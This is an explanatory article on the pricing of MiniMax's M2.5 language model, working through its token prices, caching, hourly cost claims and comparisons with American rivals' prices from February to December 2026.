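# MiniMax M2.5: its prices, its 10 billion active parameters and the speed of M2.5-Lightning

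## What is MiniMax M2.5, and how are models like it priced?

MiniMax M2.5 is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, which the Chinese company MiniMax released on 12 February 2026. MiniMax built it mainly to work as an agent, which means that it carries out long tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, step by step with tools like a web browser or a command line. The company's marketing focused on price and speed. In the launch announcement, MiniMax promised "intelligence too cheap to meter" and compared its prices with those of the leading American models.

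### The company and the M2 series

MiniMax is a Shanghai company founded in 2021 by former employees of SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision firm, according to The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises "intelligence too cheap to meter"*. It also makes models that generate video, speech and music. It listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on 9 January 2026, about a month before M2.5 came out. TechNode (2026) reported at the time that the company counted 212 million users in more than 200 countries. MiniMax already earned most of its revenue outside China when it chose to compare its prices with American ones. The share was 73.1% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026).

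M2.5 is the third of four models that MiniMax released in under five months. The release log in MiniMax's *Models* lists M2 on 27 October 2025, M2.1 on 22 December, M2.5 in February 2026 and M2.7 on 18 March. The company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes one underlying design and attributes most of the improvement between versions to further training on top of it. The report's description of M2's size and structure therefore also applies to M2.5.

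MiniMax has since released M3, in June 2026, and M3.1 Flash, in October. M3.1 Flash is much larger, with about 428 billion parameters according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). MiniMax still sells M2.5 but lists it under "Legacy Models". The American models in the original comparison also have successors. The price claim is about February 2026 and should be tested against the market at that time.

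### What MiniMax released

M2.5 accepts and produces only text. MiniMax advertised it for coding, searching the web and office work in Word, PowerPoint and Excel. The company relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

One of the two ways to get the model is to pay MiniMax to run it. MiniMax offers two versions, which it calls "identical in capability". The standard version, M2.5, produces 50 tokens per second (a token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word). M2.5-Lightning produces 100 and costs more. It appears in the API price list as MiniMax-M2.5-highspeed.

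People can also run the model themselves, because MiniMax published its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers set during training that determine what the model writes. Anyone with enough hardware can download them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and serve the model with free software such as vLLM or SGLang. "Open weights" covers less than "open source". The European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* entry lists published weights but no published training data, so an outsider can run and modify M2.5 but could not rebuild it from scratch.

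M2.5's licence is a modified version of the MIT licence, a short text that lets people use, change and sell software more or less freely. The modification requires commercial users to credit the model, according to *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. ScanCode LicenseDB's catalogue entry *MiniMax MIT Variant 2025* preserves the wording that MiniMax used for the code of the later M2.7. That wording requires anyone who builds a commercial product on the software to "prominently display" the model's name on the user interface. The Decoder reported M2.5's licence as plain MIT, omitting the credit condition.

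MiniMax also included a second licence with the M2.5 files, the "MiniMax Model License" dated 13 February 2026. Its text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Model License M2.5*, grants royalty-free use but forbids some purposes, including any military purpose and fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights. It isn't clear how this licence relates to the modified MIT licence, which is the only one that the licence label on Hugging Face links to.

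The two licences agree on the terms that matter for price, though. Neither imposes a royalty or stops a company from running M2.5 on its own machines and selling access. Artificial Analysis reports that Fireworks, Novita and GMI Cloud were all doing so within a day of the release. The licence for the later M2.7 is stricter and requires a business to get MiniMax's written permission before any commercial use, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7* page.

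### How providers bill for a model

Most customers use the model through an API (application programming interface) rather than running it themselves. The API lets their software send text to the provider's computers and receive text back. The provider counts the tokens in both directions. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, by the estimate in MiniMax's *Pay as You Go* price list. The list price is the published rate in US dollars per million tokens.

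Input tokens, which the customer sends, are cheaper than output tokens, which the model generates. For M2.5, output tokens cost four times as much. M2.5 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its working before it replies, and this working is also billed as output. In the thread *Question about Gemini API caching pricing* on Google's forum, a developer worked through a bill for a Google model with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and 1,000 tokens of answer, all at the output rate. The reasoning made up about 91% of the output charge. A model with a low price per token can therefore still be expensive to use if it reasons at length.

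Cached input has a third, much lower rate. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text and pass on part of the saving. Such discounts are common across the industry. The French AI company Mistral charges 10% of the normal input price for cached tokens, according to its *Prompt caching* page, and OpenAI advertises discounts of up to 95%. MiniMax applies caching automatically, according to its *Prompt Caching* documentation. Its Chinese-language guide explains that the cache follows a fixed order (descriptions of tools, then standing instructions, then the conversation so far), and that a change in any of these parts can invalidate it. Because the match must run from the start of the request, software keeps its discount if it only adds new text at the end, but may lose it if it rewrites its opening instructions partway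 through a task.

Leaving aside a separate charge for writing to the cache, which also appears on MiniMax's price list, the bill for a request is then:

new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

MiniMax illustrates the rule with a request to M3.1 Flash that has 1,200 input tokens, 800 of them cached, and 300 output tokens. The request costs $0.000252, about a fortieth of a cent. Output tokens are a fifth of the total but account for 71% of the cost.

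### Why an agent buys mostly input

That example is a single short exchange. An agent's bill is quite different because the model has no memory of its own between requests. At every step, the agent's software has to resend the whole history: the instructions, everything the model has written, and everything the tools have returned.

In a hypothetical example, an agent has to fix a bug, and its first request holds 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and bug report. At each step the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and commands, and the tools return 1,500 tokens, perhaps the contents of a file. The second request therefore has 12,000 tokens of input, the third 14,000 and the tenth 28,000. Over ten steps the customer pays for 190,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output, or 38 input tokens for every output token.

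Suppose the provider charges $1 per million tokens of new input, $0.10 for cached input and $4 for output. These prices are made up, but their ratios match M2.5's. If the cache works perfectly, the customer pays the full input rate for each token only the first time they send it. They therefore pay that rate on 28,000 tokens, the length of the final request.

| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
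|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 28,000 | $1.00 | $0.0280 |
| Cached input | 162,000 | $0.10 | $0.0162 |
| Output | 5,000 | $4.00 | $0.0200 |
| Total | 195,000 | | $0.0642 |

Without caching, the same job would cost $0.21, more than three times as much. Output, which has the highest price by far, accounts for only 31% of the bill.

The imbalance between input and output gets worse as tasks get longer. If the first request has *S* tokens and each step adds *g* more, then *n* steps need *nS* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of input, and the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Taking twenty steps instead of ten would increase the input from 190,000 tokens to 580,000, while output would only double to 10,000. Caching reduces the effect a good deal, so the bill would rise to 14 cents, about 2.2 times the bill for ten steps.

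Real figures are at least as lopsided. The sample usage record in MiniMax's Chinese guide has 108 tokens of new input, 91 of output and 14,813 from the cache. In its launch announcement, MiniMax reported that M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens and took 22.8 minutes per task on SWE-Bench Verified, a test in which models repair bugs from real software projects. MiniMax didn't split the total into input and output, but a model writing a single stream at 100 tokens per second can produce at most about 137,000 tokens in that time, or 4% of the total. Nearly all the rest must have been input, and most of that was probably the same history sent repeatedly.

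MiniMax sets the price of a token, but a customer's bill for a finished piece of work, such as one repaired bug, also depends on how many steps the model takes, how much it writes and how often the cache works. The price of a token is also different from the cost of serving it, which is what MiniMax spends on chips, electricity and the like. A company can set its price well above that cost, or below it for as long as its investors are willing to pay the difference.

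### Total and active parameters

MiniMax's explanation for the low price starts with the model's design, which is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary ("dense") language model, every token passes through all of the parameters. In a mixture of experts, large parts of the network are split into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The M2 design has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time. The model has 229.9 billion parameters in total, according to MiniMax's technical report, but only 9.8 billion, or about 4%, are active, meaning that they take part in processing any one token. The provider saves money on computation, which depends on the active parameters, but not on memory, which still has to hold all of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, illustrates this with Mixtral 8x7B,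 an older model that uses 13 billion parameters per token but needs all 47 billion in memory.

### The claims under test

MiniMax made three claims about M2.5 that bear on its price:

- The model uses only about 10 billion active parameters. Artificial Analysis lists the same figure, and with the weights public, anyone can check the design. What remains open is how much cheaper this makes a token.
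- It runs at 100 tokens per second, which MiniMax described as about twice the speed of other frontier models, the most capable ones of the day. The figure belongs to M2.5-Lightning; the cheaper standard version has half that speed.
- It costs a tenth to a twentieth as much as Opus (from Anthropic), Gemini 3 Pro (from Google) and GPT-5 (from OpenAI). MiniMax attached the words "based on output price" to this comparison. The Decoder passed it on without them, as a model "ten to twenty times cheaper" than its rivals, although output may be less than a third of what an agent's owner pays for.

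## What does M2.5 cost, and does "$1 an hour" hold up?

MiniMax currently lists M2.5 at $0.30 per million tokens of new input and $1.20 per million tokens of output. M2.5-Lightning, the fast version, costs twice as much for both. Cached input costs the same on either version.

| US dollars per million tokens | M2.5 | M2.5-Lightning |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Output | $1.20 | $2.40 |
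| Cached input | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Writing to the cache | $0.375 | $0.375 |

Since the cached price doesn't double, Lightning costs less than twice as much for work that uses the cache. With perfect caching, the ten-step bug fix from the previous section would cost 1.9 cents on the standard version and 3.4 cents on Lightning.

In February 2026, M2.5 gave customers a better model at the price they were already paying. MiniMax's price list from before the release shows $0.30 and $1.20 for M2 and M2.1, and the company later charged the same for M2.7.

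### The $0.15 mistake

In the launch announcement, MiniMax priced Lightning at $0.30 for input and $2.40 for output, and said the standard version "costs half that". Taken literally, this means the standard version costs $0.15 for input and $1.20 for output. The technology news site VentureBeat read it that way and printed $0.15 in a table of model prices. MiniMax repeated the wording without correction on M2.5's Hugging Face page.

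The output price is right, but MiniMax doesn't seem to have ever sold M2.5 input at $0.15. The fast version of the previous model, M2.1, had the same input price as the standard version and double the output price, and M2.5 started out the same way. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaffer's *Day 0 Support* listed the launch-day prices for users of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' models and adds up the cost. Input was $0.30 for both versions. Two days after the launch, Price Per Token's *MiniMax M2.5 API Pricing 2026* (2026) also listed input for the standard version at $0.30.

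MiniMax has since doubled Lightning's input price to $0.60, though it isn't clear when. The increase may have come with the new name, "highspeed", which MiniMax was already using on its subscription page when M2.5 was the newest model there. The $0.375 charge for writing to the cache seems to be left over from the older price. It is 25% more than the old input price of $0.30, but well below Lightning's current input price.

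| Input / output price | Standard version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| M2.1, before the launch | $0.30 / $1.20 | $0.30 / $2.40 |
| M2.5, as announced | $0.15 / $1.20 | $0.30 / $2.40 |
| M2.5 on launch day, from Kankute and colleagues | $0.30 / $1.20 | $0.30 / $2.40 |
| M2.5, current list | $0.30 / $1.20 | $0.60 / $2.40 |

The standard version now costs half as much as Lightning, as MiniMax wrote, but only because Lightning's price rose. None of these lists fully matches the announcement.

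An agent budget based on the $0.15 figure would have been far too low, because most of the tokens an agent uses are input. Without caching, the ten-step bug fix costs 6.3 cents at the real price and 3.5 cents at the mistaken one.

### Where the hourly figures come from

MiniMax also put its prices in terms of hours. It wrote that running M2.5 continuously costs $1 an hour at 100 tokens per second and $0.30 at 50. MiniMax doesn't rent the model out by the hour, so these figures must come from the token prices. The company didn't show its calculation, but the output part is easy to rebuild:

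- Lightning writes 100 × 3,600 = 360,000 tokens in an hour. At $2.40 per million, they cost $0.86.
- The standard version writes 50 × 3,600 = 180,000 tokens. At $1.20 per million, they cost $0.22.

For output alone, both claims hold with a little to spare. That leaves about 14 cents an hour on Lightning and 8 cents on the standard version to cover all of the input. At Lightning's launch price, 14 cents bought about 450,000 tokens of new input; at the current price it buys about 230,000. On the standard version, 8 cents buys about 280,000. MiniMax may not have meant to include input and may simply have rounded up.

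The $1 an hour figure would be fair for a model that gets short instructions and writes long texts, such as one that drafts stories all day, because the customer would pay for little besides output.

The standard version costs half as much as Lightning for the same amount of text, so the drop from $1 to $0.30 an hour also overstates the saving. Its hourly cost is about a quarter of Lightning's because it writes half as many tokens at half the price per token. Writing the 360,000 tokens that Lightning produces in an hour takes the standard version two hours and costs $0.43.

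MiniMax also said a customer could have "four M2.5 instances running continuously" for a year for $10,000. Four instances would run for a total of 35,040 hours. At the standard version's $0.30 an hour, that costs $10,512, so the claim is roughly right for that version. At Lightning's $1 an hour, it costs $35,040. A reader could easily miss the difference, because the yearly figure comes straight after both hourly ones and "M2.5" is the name of both the model and its standard version.

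VentureBeat reported the claim as four "agents" working for a year, a natural reading because MiniMax built the model for agents. But an agent's bill includes far more input than the hourly figures allow for.

### What an hour of agent work costs

MiniMax's own test results allow an estimate of that bill. M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified, and the average task took 22.8 minutes. As the previous section showed, it could have written at most about 137,000 of those tokens in that time, so it read at least about 25 tokens for every one it wrote. The $1 figure covers only about 1.3 tokens of new input per token of output, even at Lightning's launch price.

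An hour is long enough for 2.63 of these tasks, which comes to 360,000 tokens of output and 8.9 million of input. Without caching, the input costs $5.34 at Lightning's current price and the output $0.86, for a total of about $6.20. If 90% of the input comes from the cache, the bill is:

| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 890,000 | $0.60 | $0.53 |
| Cached input | 8,013,000 | $0.03 | $0.24 |
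| Output | 360,000 | $2.40 | $0.86 |
| Total | 9,263,000 | | $1.64 |

Caching thus reduces the bill by almost three quarters, though it still ends up well above $1. Lightning was cheaper at launch, and the standard version is cheaper again:

| Cost of an hour of agent work | Lightning, launch price | Lightning, current price | Standard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $3.53 | $6.21 | $1.55 |
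| 90% of input cached | $1.37 | $1.64 | $0.47 |
| All input cached | $1.13 | $1.13 | $0.35 |
| MiniMax's claim | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.30 |

The column for the standard version assumes that it uses the same number of tokens per task and takes twice as long.

Even if all input were cached, which is impossible in practice because an agent always reads something new, the cost would be slightly above the claimed $1 an hour. But these estimates depend on several assumptions, some of which are unfavourable to MiniMax.

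The most important assumption is that the model writes at full speed for the whole hour. A real agent spends part of its time waiting, for example while a program's tests run. If Lightning wrote only half of the time but still got through the same total number of tokens, an hour with 90% caching would cost $1.22 at the current price and $0.95 at the launch price, which is within MiniMax's claim. Without caching, the change would hardly matter because output is such a small part of the total, and the hour would still cost $5.88.

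The estimates also assume that the agent runs one stream of text at a time. If it ran several in parallel, it could have written more than 137,000 tokens per task, which would raise the bill. MiniMax ran the test in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and didn't publish a breakdown of the tokens.

MiniMax also didn't publish the share of input that came from the cache, so 90% is a guess, though it seems reasonable. In the previous section's example, perfect caching covers 85% of the input over ten steps and 92% over twenty. MiniMax's sample usage record shows 99%, but only for a single request. The share would be much lower for an agent whose software often rewrites its instructions.

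Finally, the estimates leave out the charge for writing to the cache. In the worst case, if MiniMax added that charge to the normal price for all new input, the $1.64 would become $1.97.

An agent on Lightning probably costs between $1 and $2 an hour with good caching and up to about $6 with none. MiniMax's $1 figure is at the bottom of this range. The company mentioned caching in one five-word sentence of its announcement, but didn't say that the $1 figure depends on it for the kind of work the model was built for.

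The yearly claim also depends on caching. Four agents on the standard version would cost about $16,500 a year with 90% caching and about $54,000 without it. A company might still find this cheap, but it would need to know which figure to expect before setting a budget.

An hour is also an odd unit for measuring an agent's cost, since a faster agent uses more tokens in that time. M2.1 used 3.72 million tokens per SWE-Bench task and took 31.3 minutes, or about 7.1 million tokens an hour. M2.5 uses about 9.3 million an hour. At the same token prices and with a similar mix of input and output, an hour of M2.5 costs roughly 30% more than an hour of M2.1, although M2.5 uses fewer tokens per task.

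### "Too cheap to meter"

MiniMax's announcement uses a slogan from 1954, when Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tells the story of the phrase in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*.

Strauss didn't name the source of this electricity, and people have argued about it since. Defenders of the nuclear industry have maintained that he meant fusion, then the subject of a secret research programme, rather than the fission used in nuclear power plants. Wellock found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, reporters on a radio programme asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and compared it with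 water, which he said was already too cheap to meter. He was far more cautious when he spoke publicly about fusion the following year.

Power companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth" because most of a customer's bill would remain even if fuel were free. The trade journal *Electrical World* warned that the slogan could make it harder to explain to customers what electricity really cost.

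Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped bring the phrase into AI. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". He expected its cost to eventually fall close to that of electricity, which utilities still meter. In March 2026, a month after MiniMax used the slogan, he told a BlackRock infrastructure conference that people would buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity or water, according to IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that he said in the same talk that he still wanted to make it "too cheap to meter", but admitted the phrase "didn't quite work" for energy.

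MiniMax went further than Altman and presented the promise as already fulfilled, describing M2.5 at the top of its announcement as "delivering on the promise of intelligence too cheap to meter". Further down, it wrote more cautiously that M2.5 was "close to realizing" the goal of agents that people can run without worrying about cost.

Strauss's comparison with water suggests that the phrase literally describes a product so cheap that measuring each customer's use isn't worth the trouble. The supplier can then charge everyone a flat fee. By this standard the claim is false, because MiniMax counts every token. The billing rules on a later MiniMax pricing page define the charge as actual usage multiplied by the unit price.

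The looser meaning, that customers needn't think about the bill, is true for some of them. A thousand tokens of output, or about 750 words, cost around an eighth of a cent on the standard version, so someone who asks M2.5 a few dozen questions a day would hardly notice the charge. But the same was true of older and weaker models. In July 2024, OpenAI launched a small model at half of M2.5's price for both input and output (*GPT‑4o mini*, 2024). A low price would make the most difference for agents, but they use millions of tokens per task, so their owners still have to watch the bill.

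### Subscriptions and their quotas

MiniMax does sell access for a flat fee through its subscriptions, which come closer to Strauss's idea. The MiniMax subscription page from M2.5's time offered these monthly prices, with a discount of about a sixth for paying by the year:

| Quota per five hours | Standard plan | High-speed plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts | $10 | not offered |
| 300 prompts | $20 | $40 |
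| 1,000 prompts | $50 | $80 |
| 2,000 prompts | not offered | $150 |

The standard plans covered M2.5 and its predecessors, and the high-speed plans added Lightning. Subscribers didn't pay by the token, but MiniMax had to count prompts to enforce the quota.

A prompt here is probably a user instruction, which can lead an agent to send many requests to the model. When M2.7 came out, MiniMax kept the same six prices but stated the quotas in requests instead of prompts, and every number was exactly fifteen times larger. The $10 plan, for example, went from 100 prompts to 1,500 requests. MiniMax had apparently been assuming about fifteen requests per prompt.

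With that ratio, one can compare a subscription with the list price. Suppose each request matches the sample in MiniMax's Chinese guide, with about 15,000 tokens, nearly all of them cached input. At M2.5's list prices, each request would cost about 0.06 cents, and a full quota of 1,500 requests would cost $0.88. A subscriber on the $10 plan who used the full quota twelve times in a month would therefore pay less than the list price. A 30-day month has 144 five-hour periods, so the quota would limit even someone who ran an agent day and night to about $127 worth of tokens for $10.

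MiniMax has since tightened the terms. According to its documentation, a later version of the plan, at $20, $50 and $120 a month, added a weekly quota to the five-hour one. The current subscription, M Plan, has both quotas and covers MiniMax's video, image and audio models as well as text. MiniMax warns that rate limits may tighten further at busy times. It intends the plan for individual developers and recommends pay-as-you-go, billed per token, to anyone running a product on the model.

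## Is M2.5 ten to twenty times cheaper than Western models?

M2.5 was ten to twenty times cheaper than most of the models MiniMax named, measured by output price. In February 2026, output from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 21 times as much per token as output from the standard version of M2.5. The ratio was about 12 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, exactly 10 for Gemini 3 Pro and about 8 for the original GPT-5. Only Opus 4.6 had an input price more than ten times that of M2.5.

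### The prices in February 2026

| US dollars per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | $0.30 | $0.03 | $1.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $0.175 | $14.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 |
| GPT-5 | ~$1.25 | ~$0.125 | ~$10.00 |

MiniMax did not specify which version of Opus it meant, but Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists the same prices for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Tech Monitor's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Opus 4.6 for long-context workloads* confirms that these prices applied when Opus 4.6 launched, a week before M2.5 came out.

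It is unclear which model MiniMax meant by "GPT-5". The newest general model in that family priced on OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page, which predates M2.5's launch, is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. MiniMax's claim holds for all three companies if it meant GPT-5.2, but the ratio falls short of ten if it meant the original GPT-5 of August 2025. The tildes mark GPT-5's prices, which are widely quoted but less certain than the rest.

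Google retired Gemini 3 Pro soon after MiniMax made the comparison. *Gemini 3 Pro (Preview)*, a page from the reseller LLM Gateway, dates the model's deprecation to 27 February and still shows the old prices. Google charges the same for the successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The table leaves out surcharges for very long prompts. Above 200,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 cost $10 for input and $37.50 for output at launch, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, and Gemini 3 Pro cost $4 and $18. M2.5 can't take prompts much longer than 200,000 tokens.

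### What the choice of yardstick does

The ratios depend a good deal on which price one compares:

| Rival's price divided by M2.5's | Output | New input | Cached input | 55-step bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

The last column shows the cost of a longer version of the hypothetical bug fix from the first section. It takes 55 steps instead of ten and uses about 3.5 million tokens, the average MiniMax reported for a SWE-Bench Verified task. If the cache works perfectly, the customer pays for 118,000 tokens of new input, 3.4 million of cached input and 27,500 of output. This costs 17 cents on M2.5, $2.98 on Opus 4.6 and $1.19 on GPT-5.2, excluding charges for writing to the cache or storing text in it. The comparison also assumes that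 every model needs the same number of tokens, although in practice the number differs between models.

M2.5 looks cheapest when models are compared on output prices, because MiniMax charges relatively little extra for output. An output token costs four times as much as a new input token on M2.5, five times as much on Opus, six on Gemini 3 Pro and eight on GPT-5.2. Comparing input prices instead halves the ratio of GPT-5.2's price to M2.5's. The ratio changes least for Opus, whose price structure is close to M2.5's.

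Adding cached input to the comparison changes nothing for February. All four companies charged a tenth of their input price for it, so the ratios are the same as for new input. The ratio for a whole job is therefore a weighted average of just two numbers:

*s* × output ratio + (1 − *s*) × input ratio

Here *s* is the share of the M2.5 bill that comes from output. In the 55-step bug fix, *s* is 19.4%, so GPT-5.2 would cost 0.194 × 11.67 + 0.806 × 5.83, or about 7, times as much as M2.5.

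By the same formula, M2.5 would be at least ten times cheaper than GPT-5.2 only if output made up at least 71% of the M2.5 bill. Without caching, that means at least five tokens written for every eight read. A request for a long story from a short outline would easily meet that threshold, but an agent that reads 25 or more tokens for each one it writes would not. M2.5 is ten times cheaper than Gemini 3 Pro only if there is no input at all.

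Price trackers often combine input and output prices into one number, which also depends on how they weight the two. The blended prices in CostBench's *All Google Gemini API Plans & Pricing* fit a mix of three input tokens to one output token. With that mix, M2.5 costs $0.53 per million tokens, and the price is 19 times as high for Opus 4.6, 9.2 times for GPT-5.2, 8.6 times for Gemini 3 Pro and 6.5 times for GPT-5. These ratios are closer to MiniMax's claim than the bug-fix ratios because the mix has a far larger share of output than an agent produces.

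Caching can affect cost more than the choice of model does. If a customer's software keeps breaking the cache, the 55-step job costs $1.09 on M2.5, barely less than the $1.19 it costs on GPT-5.2 with caching. On GPT-5 with caching, it would cost about 85 cents, less than on M2.5 without caching.

### Speed and bulk discounts

MiniMax's price ratio applies to the standard version of M2.5. M2.5-Lightning is twice as fast but its output price is double, so the output price ratios halve to 10.4 for Opus, 5.8 for GPT-5.2, 5 for Gemini 3 Pro and about 4 for GPT-5. A customer who wants the faster version gets a tenfold saving only in comparison with Opus.

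Anthropic also charged extra for speed, and its surcharge was much higher. Its fast mode for Opus 4.6 generated output up to 2.5 times faster at six times the normal price, or $30 for input and $150 for output. Lightning was 62 times cheaper on output. This is probably the most favourable comparison MiniMax could have made, though few customers would have been choosing between the two.

Anthropic halves its prices for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later. With this discount, Opus 4.6 cost $2.50 for input and $12.50 for output, about 8 and 10 times as much as M2.5. Google Cloud also charges half price for batches on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lowers its output price to 5 times M2.5's. MiniMax's price list has no batch discount for M2.5.

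### Are flagships the right comparison?

MiniMax compared M2.5 with the most expensive general models on the market, arguing that it could do the same work, at least in programming. M2.5 solved 80.2% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. MiniMax also ran the test with two other coding agents and reported that M2.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on both, by 79.7% to 78.9% on Droid and by 76.1% to 75.9% on OpenCode.

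These gaps are too small to show that M2.5 was better, but they support the claim that it was about as good at this kind of task. However, MiniMax ran the tests itself, and bug fixing is only one use of a language model. Opus 4.6 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Customers who needed that broader ability couldn't replace Opus with M2.5, however low its price. Those with simple tasks didn't need Opus and would have been looking at smaller models.

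The smaller models were much closer to M2.5 in price:

| February 2026, per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output | 55-step bug fix | Cost relative to M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $1.79 | 10.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $5.00 | $0.60 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $0.05 | $3.00 | $0.31 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 | ~$0.025 | ~$2.00 | ~$0.17 | 1.0 |
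| M2.5 | $0.30 | $0.03 | $1.20 | $0.17 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | ~$0.28 | ~$0.028 | ~$0.42 | ~$0.14 | 0.8 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini charged less than M2.5 for input and more for output, so the bug fix would have cost almost the same with either model. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was even cheaper, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens.

Anthropic's models were the exception. Even its mid-range model, Sonnet 4.5, cost at least ten times as much as M2.5 by every measure in the table. "Ten to twenty times cheaper than Claude" would have been a fair description for anyone comparing M2.5 with Sonnet or Opus.

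DeepSeek, another Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, undercut M2.5 on all three prices and charged about a third as much for output. M2.5's price was therefore not unusual among Chinese open-weight models, but MiniMax could argue that it offered a better model at roughly the usual price.

### How the gap has changed by December 2026

The price gap had already shrunk before M2.5 came out. When MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, also at $1.20 for output, Anthropic's most expensive current model was Opus 4.1 at $75, or 62 times as much. A month later Anthropic released Opus 4.5 at $25, which cut the ratio to 21 while MiniMax's price stayed the same.

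MiniMax has kept M2.5's headline prices of $0.30 for new input and $1.20 for output on both M2.7 and M3. Its price list shows M3's prices next to crossed-out ones twice as high, with the label "Permanent 50% off". Because the discount is permanent, the crossed-out prices mostly make the actual ones look lower, but they suggest that MiniMax originally meant to charge twice as much for M3 as for M2.5. MiniMax still charges the crossed-out prices for prompts longer than 512,000 tokens.

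The price of cached input, however, has doubled, from $0.03 on M2.5 to $0.06 on both M2.7 and M3. A customer who moves to a newer model at seemingly unchanged prices would therefore pay 27 cents instead of 17 for the 55-step bug fix, an increase of 60%.

MiniMax has raised its rate for cached input to 20% of the input price, while the American companies have lowered theirs on some models. In February the American companies charged 10%. OpenAI now charges 5% on GPT-6.2, and Google charges 5% on Gemini 4. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, the company still charges 10% on most models, but it charges 5% on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model.

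| December 2026, per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output | 55-step bug fix | Cost relative to M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $3.40 | 12.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $2.72 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.70 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.70 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $1.19 | 4.4 |
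| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.85 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 | $0.43 | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | $0.30 | $0.06 | $1.20 | $0.27 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.06 | 0.2 |

The prices for GPT-6.2 come from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, and those for Terra and Luna come from an earlier copy of the same list. The price of Fable 5.2 is on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

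Whether the price gap has widened depends on how it is measured, even more than it did in February. By output price, the gap with the most expensive models has widened. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 cost 33 times as much as M3, and Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon cost 17 times as much. On this measure, MiniMax could now claim a larger gap than the ten to twenty times it claimed for M2.5.

For an agent that relies on the cache, the price gap between MiniMax and Anthropic has narrowed. Opus cost 17.5 times as much as M2.5 for the bug fix in February and now costs 6.2 times as much as M3. The job became 43% cheaper on Opus and 60% more expensive on MiniMax's newer model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* page, which now also covers Opus 5.5, describes cache reads as "a large share of the cost of long-running agentic work". With Opus 5.5, Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 60% but cut input and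 output prices by only 20%.

OpenAI made price cuts of the same size when it replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026). But OpenAI's top model is now further from MiniMax's in price than GPT-5.2 was, because OpenAI charges far more for Astra than it did for GPT-5.2, its flagship in February. OpenAI's mid-range model, Sol, costs only about three times as much as M3 for the bug fix.

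Comparisons of list prices can go out of date overnight. Google's flagship ratio has fallen slightly, from 7.3 to 6.2, but it doubled at the start of December, when a promotion ended. Until 30 November Google sold Gemini 4 Argon at $2 for input and $10 for output, and the bug fix cost 85 cents.

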